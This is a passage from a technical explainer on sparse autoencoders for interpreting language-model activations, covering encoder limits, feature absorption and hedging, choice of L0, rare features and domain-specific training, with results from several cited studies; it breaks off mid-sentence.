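The compressed-sensing condition also assumes that the feature directions are known and only their strengths, called the code, have to be recovered. An SAE has to learn the directions too, which together are called the dictionary. A single activation vector can be enough to determine its own code, but learning the dictionary takes many activations that combine the features in different ways. If two features always occurred together at equal strengths, the data would contain only their sum, and no method could separate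 them. Some theorems guarantee a unique dictionary when the data is sparse and varied enough, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for every activation. An SAE instead uses one trained encoder, which produces each code in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the accuracy it loses is the amortisation gap.

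O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero for an encoder that applies a linear map and then ReLU. The three directions in the plane show why. A latent that should output the strength of feature 1 outputs *w*·*a* + *b* when it fires, where *w* is its encoder direction and *b* is its bias.

- To be right for feature 1 alone at every strength, it needs *b* = 0 and *w*·*d*₁ = 1.
- To stay right when feature 2 is also active, it needs *w*·*d*₂ = 0.
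- To stay right when feature 3 is also active, it needs *w*·*d*₃ = 0.

The three directions add up to zero, so the last two requirements force *w*·*d*₁ to be 0 as well, which contradicts the first.

The general proof applies the same argument to all *n* features at once. Each latent would have to be unaffected by every feature except its own, which is possible only if the feature directions are linearly independent. A space with fewer than *n* dimensions cannot contain *n* independent directions. The argument does not depend on how an encoder selects which latents fire, so changing that rule does not avoid the problem as long as active latents still output a linear reading.

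The theorem shows only that a one-pass encoder cannot exactly recover every possible combination. Such an encoder can still be approximately right on most of the combinations that occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier theorems guarantee this for random codes when the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. An encoder with several layers or repeated steps can also avoid the limit. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured by experiment.

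In their synthetic tests they scored codes by the mean correlation coefficient. This pairs each latent with one true feature and averages the correlation between their strengths across inputs, so 1 is perfect. The small dataset in the table served for three tests:

- With the true codes as training targets, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
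- With the true dictionary fixed, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. Optimizing the code separately for each input, starting from the SAE's output, scored highest.
- With neither known, SAEs and MLPs recovered codes about equally well, and sparse coding did over 10% better. MLPs and sparse coding both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's.

They repeated the first test on the large dataset, and the MLPs' advantage was slightly bigger, even though typical interference is only about half that of the small dataset. So √(*k*/*d*) alone does not predict how much a simple encoder loses. The advantage may be bigger because the large dataset has more features per dimension.

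Sparse coding's lead may be partly an artifact of how the data was generated. The feature strengths came from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent cannot output negative numbers, but the version of sparse coding tested can. The lead also shrank when some features were much more common and stronger than others, as they probably are in language models.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders, each with 16,896 latents, on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens of web text. For sparse coding, they used the locally competitive algorithm with 100 optimization steps per batch.

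| Encoder | Normalized error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | about 18.6, ignoring tiny values | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder cut the error by about a tenth while using fewer active latents. Sparse coding had the highest error here. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this at least partly to poor tuning, though its codes were also much sparser.

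The F1 scores come from automated interpretability scoring of 500 latents per method with GPT-4o, using descriptions based on each latent's ten strongest activations. The MLP's higher score is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find latents that are less interpretable. It does not settle Bricken and colleagues' concern that such an encoder might find features the language model itself cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the MLP did so much better.

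### Encoder or dictionary

A better encoder helps little if the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated encoder problems from dictionary problems by replacing one part at a time on synthetic data with random directions. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that starts from an empty code for each activation and repeatedly reduces the reconstruction error while pushing small strengths to zero.

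They also tested whether the methods worked on new combinations of features. The first feature appeared only alongside features from one half of the set during training, and only alongside features from the other half during testing. In the example of three directions in the plane, suppose feature 1 occurs with feature 2 in training but never with feature 3. A latent with *w*·*d*₁ = 1, *w*·*d*₂ = 0 and *w*·*d*₃ = −1 is then right on every training example. But when features 1 and 3 appear together at equal strength, it outputs 0 and misses feature 1.

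With the true dictionary, FISTA reached a mean correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, for datasets of 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained enough information for recovery, and crowding alone did not prevent it.

The SAEs mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4. Replacing their encoders with FISTA but keeping their dictionaries made little difference. A classical method that used FISTA and learned its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on the smaller datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAEs' dictionaries are the bottleneck, because their directions were wrong and no encoder could correct them.

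However, with 5,000 features and a better-chosen penalty, FISTA raised the score on some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, so the encoder did matter a little. Top-k SAEs were an exception on small datasets, where their encoder seems to have been weaker than their dictionary. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 on new combinations with their dictionary. In another experiment with 100 features, the codes from their own encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45.

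The standard ReLU SAEs in this study may also have scored low partly because they were badly tuned. On the dataset with 100 features, 10 of them active, they activated about 90% of their latents, which suggests that the sparsity penalty was too weak. Too weak a penalty also led to poor feature recovery in Conjecture's toy experiments.

The classical method also failed on large datasets. At 5,000 features, its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, no better than the SAEs'. But the training set contained 5,000 activations with 10 features active in each, so each feature appeared only about ten times. The failure may come from a shortage of data as much as from the number of features. On the small dataset, the SAEs barely improved, or got worse, as the training set grew to 100,000 activations, so a shortage of data was not their problem there. The classical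 method needed only 1,000 activations to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

The swap experiment can't be run on a language model because nobody has the true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead compared, on eight datasets, how well a classifier could label texts from each method's codes.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, mean accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
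| Codes from the classical method | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

The classical method beat the top-k SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. On Pythia-70M the margin was about as large as the variation between runs, and the dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens. The texts also did not test new combinations of features. The classical method therefore works on real activations and may have a small advantage, but these results can't establish whether the encoder or the dictionary limits SAEs on them.

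The two studies' synthetic results are compatible, even though the studies seem to disagree about which part of the SAE is at fault. When O'Neill and colleagues left both the code and the dictionary unknown, optimizing the code on a finished SAE dictionary did not help much either, but using a stronger encoder during training produced a better dictionary. An SAE learns its encoder and decoder together, so a poor encoder probably does much of its damage by causing the decoder to learn the wrong directions. That is a reason to build iterative methods such as matching pursuit into training.

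### How many features a language model has

These calculations depend on *n* and *k*, and nobody knows either value for a language model. Current estimates come mostly from SAEs themselves.

Estimates of the total number of features rely on signs from Conjecture's toy experiments, such as the dictionary width at which latents begin to die. Conjecture noted that its figure of over 100,000 features is at least plausible, because the six-layer model's vocabulary alone has 50,304 tokens. But the method assumes that SAEs respond to width on real activations as they do on toy data, which is in doubt. It also counts latents, so an SAE that splits one property into ten latents inflates the estimate.

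Researchers usually use L0 to estimate how many features are active at once, but L0 depends on the method and its sparsity penalty. The three encoders that O'Neill and colleagues trained on the same GPT-2 layer had L0 values of about 36, 31 and 19. None of the three fully reconstructed the activations, and the missing part may contain more active features.

The uncertainty about *k* matters more than the uncertainty about *n*. With *C* = 2, a 768-dimensional space can support about 50 active features out of 100,000, or 37 out of a million, so a tenfold error in *n* changes the limit only modestly. If 100 features out of 100,000 were active, however, recovery would take about 1,380 dimensions. Earlier work found the most interpretable latents at L0 values from 20 to 200, which fall on both sides of the limit, so GPT-2's activations might be easily sparse enough for recovery or far too crowded.

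Even within that limit, an SAE would have to learn the dictionary. Features in real text don't combine at random, and those that nearly always appear together can look like a single feature.

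## Features that are nested, correlated or rare

Toy data is easiest when features occur independently and equally often. The presence of one feature then gives no information about the others, so an SAE gains little by mixing two features in one latent. Training also includes equally many examples of each feature, and if the features are equally strong, each contributes equally to the loss.

In language, by contrast, features can be nested, correlated or rare. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", which a model might represent with the features "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". "Country" is nested within "noun", since the name of a country is always a noun. Other features are correlated, and "noun" is far more common than "North America". The synthetic data in SynthSAEBench imitates these properties. Chanin says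 that some of its 16,384 features form a four-level hierarchy, and that firing frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few features fire often and thousands fire rarely.

### Absorption

Nested features can mislead an SAE even if each has a fixed direction and the dictionary has room for all of them. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" has the direction (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when active. A token about some other animal gives the activation (1, 0), while a token about a dog gives (1, 1) because every dog is an animal.

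The intended dictionary has one latent for each direction. When the input is a dog, both latents fire at strength 1, so L0 and the L1 norm are both 2. If the dog latent instead points halfway between the two directions, along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the dog by itself by firing at strength 1.41. L0 is then 1 and the L1 norm is 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the merged latent has the lower loss at any positive L1 coefficient.

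The animal latent now has to stay off when a dog is present. An encoder direction of (1, −1) achieves this, since its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). The latent therefore fires on animals other than dogs. Someone who looks at examples where it fires will see only animals and probably label it "animal".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that the loss falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction. In their proof, the L1 penalty on a dog is 2 − δ, where δ is the share taken over. Their decoder columns can have any length, so the penalty falls to 1 at full absorption. If the columns have length 1, the penalty is √(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. In both cases, gradient descent can reach full absorption without the loss ever rising along the way.

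An SAE with four latents, tested on four perpendicular features, recovered them all perfectly when they fired independently. When feature 1 could fire only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 1 absorbed the direction of feature 0, while the latents for the two independent features stayed correct.

Absorption occurred even when the features were not perfectly nested. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, the latent for feature 0 still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Varying the strength of feature 0 also caused partial absorption. The latent for feature 0 then made small corrections, firing at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and turning off when feature 0 weakened to 0.75.

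Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed budget of active latents did not help either. A merged latent frees a place in the budget for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

### First letters in real models

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature that covers many specific ones and has labels that are easy to check. They used the first letter of a word. For example, the general feature "starts with S" applies to every occurrence of "short".

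They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ended in a word followed by "has the first letter:" and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on labeled activations and found the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

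No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activated on variants of "short" instead.

Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model became much less confident that "short" starts with S. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information in a latent that seemed to represent one word.

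To measure how common this is, they calculated an absorption rate:

- For each letter, they collected every latent that improved detection noticeably. A clean division into one latent for "L" and one for "l" therefore did not count as an error.
- They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired.
- A word counted as absorbed if one other latent pointed slightly along the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent.
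- The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The paper plots these absorption rates but gives no overall figure. The rates varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. They were higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including smaller sets of SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurements also stop at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

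Widening the dictionary therefore worsens absorption. A wide dictionary has latents for thousands of single words, such as "short", that a narrow one may lack, and each can take over part of a more general feature.

The term also has a second meaning. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite case, in which one general direction replaces the specific features. Suppose *k* specific features are active and each adds a part of size α that the general direction does not cover. One general latent saves *k* − 1 active latents but leaves a squared error of *k*α². If each active latent costs λ, the general latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

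$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two active features and 0.28 for ten. So nested features can cause an SAE to lose the general feature on some inputs or lose the specific features altogether, depending on the penalty and on how much the specific features add.

### Hedging

The error in the animal and dog example requires a latent for each feature. A dictionary with room for only one of two related features makes a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

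Suppose the only latent fires at strength 1 whenever feature 1 is present and never otherwise. Squared error is lowest when the SAE outputs the average activation for each of these two cases. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the feature directions, the best output is:

- *P*(2 | not 1) *d*₂ when the latent is off, which the decoder bias has to supply
- *d*₁ + *P*(2 | 1) *d*₂ when the latent is on

The latent's own direction has to supply the difference:

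$$d_1 + \left[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\right] d_2$$

The bracket is zero only if the features are independent. The table compares this formula with what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features.

| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | *P*(2 given 1) | *P*(2 without 1) | Share of *d*₂ by the formula | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
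| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 alone |
| Nested inside feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | mixes in feature 2, at about a quarter of feature 1's share |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | mixes in feature 2 unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | mixes in the opposite of feature 2 |

In the nested case, a latent that points purely along feature 1 has a squared error of 1 on the 20% of its firings that include feature 2, for an average of 0.2. A latent that mixes in 0.2 of feature 2 is off by 0.8 on those firings and by 0.2 on the rest, but its average squared error is only 0.16. The trained latent's larger share of feature 2 fits this account, because its encoder also responds to feature 2 and makes the latent fire more strongly when both features are present.

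A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only between positively correlated features. In that case, a latent for feature 1 that includes part of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. A nested feature never occurs without its parent, and a negative component never causes extra firing, so the penalty does little to prevent hedging in those cases.

With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly when they were not nested. Conjecture's toy data also had correlated features, and SAEs with enough latents recovered them. Correlation therefore seems to cause hedging mainly when the dictionary is too narrow, as dictionaries for language models probably are.

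Hedging adds a positive dog component to both the encoder and the decoder of the animal latent. Absorption adds a negative dog component to the encoder, which keeps the latent off when dogs are present, but the decoder still points along "animal". A dog component in the animal latent's decoder is therefore a sign of hedging.

Chanin and colleagues used this sign to measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it on another 250 million tokens, and gave an unextended copy the same extra training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old direction should lose that part. The hedging degree measures how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along 64 random directions.

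In a separate case study with a single added latent, the new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost most of this direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute common in such links. A general and specific pair like this should produce hedging.

The hedging degree fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, but it never reached zero. The lowest values may partly reflect the choice of baseline. SAE directions concentrate where activations vary most, so old and new latents might overlap more than random directions do even without hedging.

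Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but worsens absorption. This trade-off also limits nested dictionaries, a later remedy for absorption, because their inner levels act as narrow SAEs and so are prone to hedging.

Hedging improves reconstruction scores, so it does not show up in them as a fault. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance while slightly lowering the latents' F1 scores.

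### An L0 below the true value

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* treats this as another form of hedging, caused by too few active latents instead of a narrow dictionary.

The smallest test had five perpendicular features, with two active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, those latents gained a negative component instead.

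Negative correlations matter because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. If L0 is too low, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear in the same text.

A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. The SAE recovered them exactly at an L0 of 11. At 18 it still learned many correct latents, but at 5 every latent was wrong. When the researchers limited the true dictionary to five active latents, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the wrong dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the true one.

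Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the design with the better reconstruction at each L0. This method would rank the true dictionary below a wrong one whenever the L0 was too low.

Too high an L0 also has drawbacks. *Position* (2025), which argues for SAEs that learn the same features across training runs, notes that extra active latents can lead to near-duplicates and make the learned features depend more on the random initialization.

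The true L0 is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixed latents that can be measured without it. Most features are absent from any given activation, so in a clean dictionary most latent directions should have a dot product near zero with that activation. Latents that mix several features overlap with whichever features are present, which spreads the dot products out.

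They compute the score by subtracting the decoder bias from each activation, taking the result's dot product with every latent direction, and sorting these products over a batch. The score is the value at a rank far beyond any plausible L0, usually about half the dictionary width per activation. A low score suggests little mixing. On the toy data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They applied it to SAEs with 32,768 latents. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the score was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. For layer 5, and for a layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used a few selected latents performed best in about the same L0 range. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

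The score is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. It rose at low L0 in every case but sometimes stayed almost flat at high L0. A single L0 may also not suit the whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents for Gemma-2-2B seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. In the first-letter experiments, single latents usually detected letters best at an L0 of 25 to 100, and the best value differed between letters. Starting the search too high is safer than starting too low, because toy SAEs that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover when the researchers corrected it.

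Making an SAE wider does not address this problem. In the toy experiments, the SAEs learned the wrong directions even though they had a latent available for every feature.

### Known concepts with controlled correlations

These explanations suggest that an SAE should do worse as the concepts in its training data become more correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with about 382,000 sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). By repeating some sentences more often, the researchers could control how often, for example, positive sentiment and science occurred together.

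The score was the correlation between each concept value's label and the activation of the latent that best matched it, averaged over the concepts. Probes trained with labels scored well above SAEs until the correlation between the two chosen concepts reached about 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. SpADE, a design that makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts, showed the same pattern.

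SSAE, which trains on the difference between the activations of two sentences, withstood correlation best. Its score stayed steady even when the two concepts always occurred together. A theorem predicts this under certain conditions, because such differences reflect what changes between sentences rather than what usually occurs together.

Most latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier's performance generally leveled off at about ten latents per concept. This resembles feature splitting more than feature hedging, so a wider autoencoder seems unlikely to help.

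The researchers then steered the models by setting the best latent for a concept value to five times its highest activation and measuring the effect on every concept. Selectivity is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Because the sum covers seven to nine other values, a selectivity of 0.3 means the intended effect is two to three times the average unintended one. But steering often changed concepts that the latent did not seem to represent.

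Correlation in the SAE's training data does not explain this. For standard ReLU SAEs on Pythia-70M, average selectivity was 0.29 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.31 at 0.9. Interactions between latents are not the cause either, because steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Drawing on earlier work, Mueller and colleagues suggest that the latents that detect a concept in the input may mostly differ from those that control it in the output. Also, repeating sentences in the SAE's training data could not change correlations already present in the language models' representations, since the models had learned from ordinary text.

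Mueller and colleagues found that SAEs trained on their sentences isolated the four concepts about as well as public SAEs trained on general text. They had expected training on their sentences to give better results. In the names task in GPT-2 Small, however, SAEs trained on task data gave much better control than SAEs trained on general text. The results may differ because tense and sentiment are common in ordinary text, while a particular name in a particular role is rare.

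### Rare features

Frequency matters because the loss is an average over activations. If a feature occurs with probability *p* and strength *c*, and no latent covers it, the average squared error rises by about *pc*². A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would need to be 100 times as strong as one that occurs once in a hundred to affect the loss equally. Among equally frequent features, the *c*² factor favors stronger ones, as in occlusion.

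Suppose a model has 16,384 equally strong features, and each feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The 4,096 most common features then account for about 87% of all firings. An SAE with 4,096 latents could leave out the other three-quarters of the features and still explain most of the variance. Each doubling of the width would cover about another 7% of the firings but require twice as many new latents as the previous doubling.

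Rare features are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that a rarer feature gets a smaller update for the same error in its decoder direction. If feature frequency is proportional to rank^−α, the slowest of *K* features takes at least *K*^α times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. With 16,384 features, this minimum is 128 times for α = 0.5 and 16,384 times for α = 1.

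The result applies to plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the updates, which probably reduces the difference. As a remedy, the paper proposes rescaling the updates so that frequency cancels out exactly.

Larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts, but a new latent does not necessarily represent a new feature. Suppose a common feature occurs on 10% of tokens, and a second latent for it would reduce the squared error by 0.01 on each of those tokens. The average gain is 0.001, the same as from representing a missing feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a thousand tokens. If the missing feature is rarer than that, splitting the common feature lowers the loss more.

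*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out when common features could take up most of a dictionary's latents. It assumes that a feature's frequency falls as its rank to the power −(1 + α), and that the error on a common feature falls as the number of its latents to the power −β. If β is smaller than α, huge numbers of latents can accumulate on common features. Neither exponent is known for language models, so the paper leaves open whether this happens in them. In some of its toy experiments, extra latents on a common feature soon stopped reducing the error, which would leave more latents for rare features.

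Wider SAEs also do not learn all features equally reliably. In synthetic experiments, *Position* found that an SAE learned a group of features consistently only if enough latents went to that group. In larger dictionaries, a feature's frequency was more strongly linked to how reproducibly SAEs learned it.

Another approach is to make rare features more frequent in the training data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens of web text may occur once in a thousand tokens of medical text, which would raise its weight in the loss a thousandfold without adding latents.

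## How the training text limits what is learned

Training on medical text makes medical features more frequent, but it also changes other things. An SAE trained on one domain could do better there than a broad SAE for several reasons:

- Capacity: fewer features compete for the same number of latents, so more of the domain's features get one.
- Match: the test text resembles the training text, while a broad SAE may have seen little like it.
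- Simplicity: activations on narrow text may vary in fewer ways, so an SAE needs fewer latents to reconstruct them.

If capacity is the limit, a wide enough broad SAE should match a task SAE. But extra width cannot help an SAE learn a feature that never occurs in its training text, because no term in the loss rewards a latent for it. The simplicity of task text can explain why a task SAE scores higher on task text than a broad SAE scores on general text. It explains much less when both are tested on the same task text, since that text is equally simple for both.

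The effects of an SAE's capacity and of how well its training text matches the target domain are hard to separate in practice. General text usually contains a little of every domain, so an SAE trained on it has some chance to learn each domain's features. When the SAE has too few latents for all these features, whether a feature gets one depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text.

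### Features that broad SAEs miss

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites this example from Templeton and colleagues (2024) as a sign that the model has many more features than the SAE found, and that a larger SAE might extract them.

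The example fits the capacity explanation, since a large sample of general text probably mentions every borough. But it may not be feasible to train a wide enough dictionary. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Templeton and colleagues found that capturing rare concepts reliably would take dictionaries with billions of latents.

A result from Kissane and colleagues (2024) looks more like mismatch. They compared SAEs trained on chat data with SAEs trained on the kind of text used for pretraining. According to O'Neill and colleagues, only the chat SAEs captured features for refusing requests. An assistant's refusals are common in chat data and probably rare in web pages, so a wider SAE trained on the same web pages might not have helped much.

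### SAEs trained on medical text

Charles O'Neill, who also led the earlier study of one-pass encoders, worked with different co-authors to test narrow training text on a much larger scale than the names task. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. They put all the examples into one format so that the SAEs would not use latents to represent differences in layout.

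The medical SAEs used the JumpReLU design, in which a latent fires only above a threshold learned during training. At every L0, they explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same capacity. Loss recovered was also consistently higher, though the paper shows this only as curves. Neither group had noticeable shrinkage, so shrinkage does not explain the difference.

The researchers also ran automated interpretability scoring on up to 1,000 latents, with GPT-4o mini writing the descriptions. They report higher scores for the medical SAEs, although the examples they print score about equally well for both groups. The examples differ mainly in what the latents detect:

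| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| The enzyme catalase in telling bacteria apart | 0.91 | "Image" and imaging in medical contexts | 0.91 |

A high score therefore shows that a description is accurate, not that the latent is useful to a doctor. Some of the medical SAE's latents are also less clinical than they first appear. One that fires on a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus seems to track the letters "lapse". The sampling may also have put Gemma Scope at a disadvantage, because it left out latents with fewer than 250 examples in the medical text, which would remove any Gemma Scope latents for rare diseases but keep the latent for "often".

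The paper describes no held-out test set for the reconstruction scores. The interpretability test used 49 million tokens from the same dataset of roughly 50 million that the SAEs trained on, so almost all of its text must have been training text. Memorization probably does not explain the whole advantage, because the SAEs trained for only about one pass through the data (49 million tokens), and the narrowest had about 3,000 training tokens per latent. But the widest had over a million latents, or one for every 47 tokens, which leaves far more room to memorize.

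Even with a clean test set, the comparison could not show whether the medical SAEs did better because they had only medical features to learn or because they were trained on the same kind of text on which they were tested. Training an SAE on 49 million tokens of general text with the same code would show how much of the difference comes from the training text. Testing the medical SAEs on general text would show how much performance they lose outside medicine, and training general-text SAEs of increasing width would show whether more latents can close the gap.

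### Adding latents to a broad SAE

Koriagin and colleagues ran some of these comparisons while testing a way to extend a finished SAE to a new domain. They freeze the original SAE and run it on text from the domain. If its reconstruction of an activation *x* is *x̂*, they train a second SAE to predict the error that remains:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE reads the same activation *x*, but its output *ê* approximates only the error. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires. In the experiments, the second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of which fired at once, compared with about 50 in the original SAE.

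They tried this on three kinds of text with two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the explained variance.

| Text | Qwen, broad SAE | With second SAE | Llama, broad SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian web pages | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |

The broad SAE for Qwen was trained on educational web pages and explained 0.719 of the variance on such text. It scored lower on all three new kinds of text, so narrow text was not easier for a broad SAE. However, activations on narrow text may vary less, which lowers explained variance for the same error. An error of 28 gives a score of 0.72 if the variance is 100, but only 0.65 if it is 80, so it is safer to compare SAEs on the same text.

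The number of new latents was the same in every case, but they helped most where the broad SAE had done worst. On Qwen, the gain was 0.081 for UN debates, 0.145 for chemistry and 0.270 for Russian. This pattern suggests a mismatch between the training text and the test text, because an SAE trained on mostly English pages would probably learn few features for Russian. If the only problem were a general shortage of latents, the gains would probably differ less.

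Koriagin and colleagues also compared other ways to adapt the Qwen SAE to UN debates. Each method used a billion tokens from the debates.

| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| 1,024 new latents added to the original SAE | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| 1,024 latents copied from a fine-tuned SAE | 0.719 | 0.703 |
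| Further training of the whole SAE (fine-tuning) | 0.515 | 0.850 |

The second SAE did no better on UN debates than 1,024 ordinary new latents that were randomly initialized, though it needed slightly fewer active latents. Most of its benefit on this text therefore came from adding latents dedicated to the domain, whether or not those latents were trained on the error.

Fine-tuning gained almost twice as much on UN debates without adding any latents. But it lowered explained variance on general text by 0.204, even though the fine-tuned SAE used 81 active latents there instead of 50. Copying over the 1,024 latents that changed most gave only a small gain, so the improvement from fine-tuning must have depended on changes throughout the dictionary.

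This would be expected if far more than 1,024 latents were useful for the domain and the SAE could add them only by giving up latents used for general text. However, fine-tuning on UN debates alone does nothing to preserve the old latents, even if the SAE has room for both old and new ones. Koriagin and colleagues also fine-tuned on mixtures of UN debates and general text, which gave a worse balance of scores than adding a second SAE. This somewhat supports the capacity explanation, because only the second SAE adds latents.

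Several second SAEs, each for a different domain, can also be used together. When SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates were all added, explained variance was 0.770 on UN debates and 0.715 on general text, close to the scores with only one added. An auditor could therefore extend a broad SAE for several domains, but would have to know in advance which domains matter.

### Changing directions without adding latents

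A mismatch can also occur when a broad SAE has suitable latents but their directions fit the new text poorly. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that changes only the decoder. The encoder stays the same, so the same latents fire at the same strengths.

Their argument is geometric. Activations on any kind of text are largest along certain directions, and these directions change with the text. Let Π_new be the projection onto the *r* strongest directions for the new text, and Π_dec the projection onto the *r* strongest directions in the SAE's dictionary. Lim and colleagues call the distance between them, Δ, the faithfulness gap. They prove that the extra squared error from projecting onto the dictionary's directions instead of the best ones satisfies

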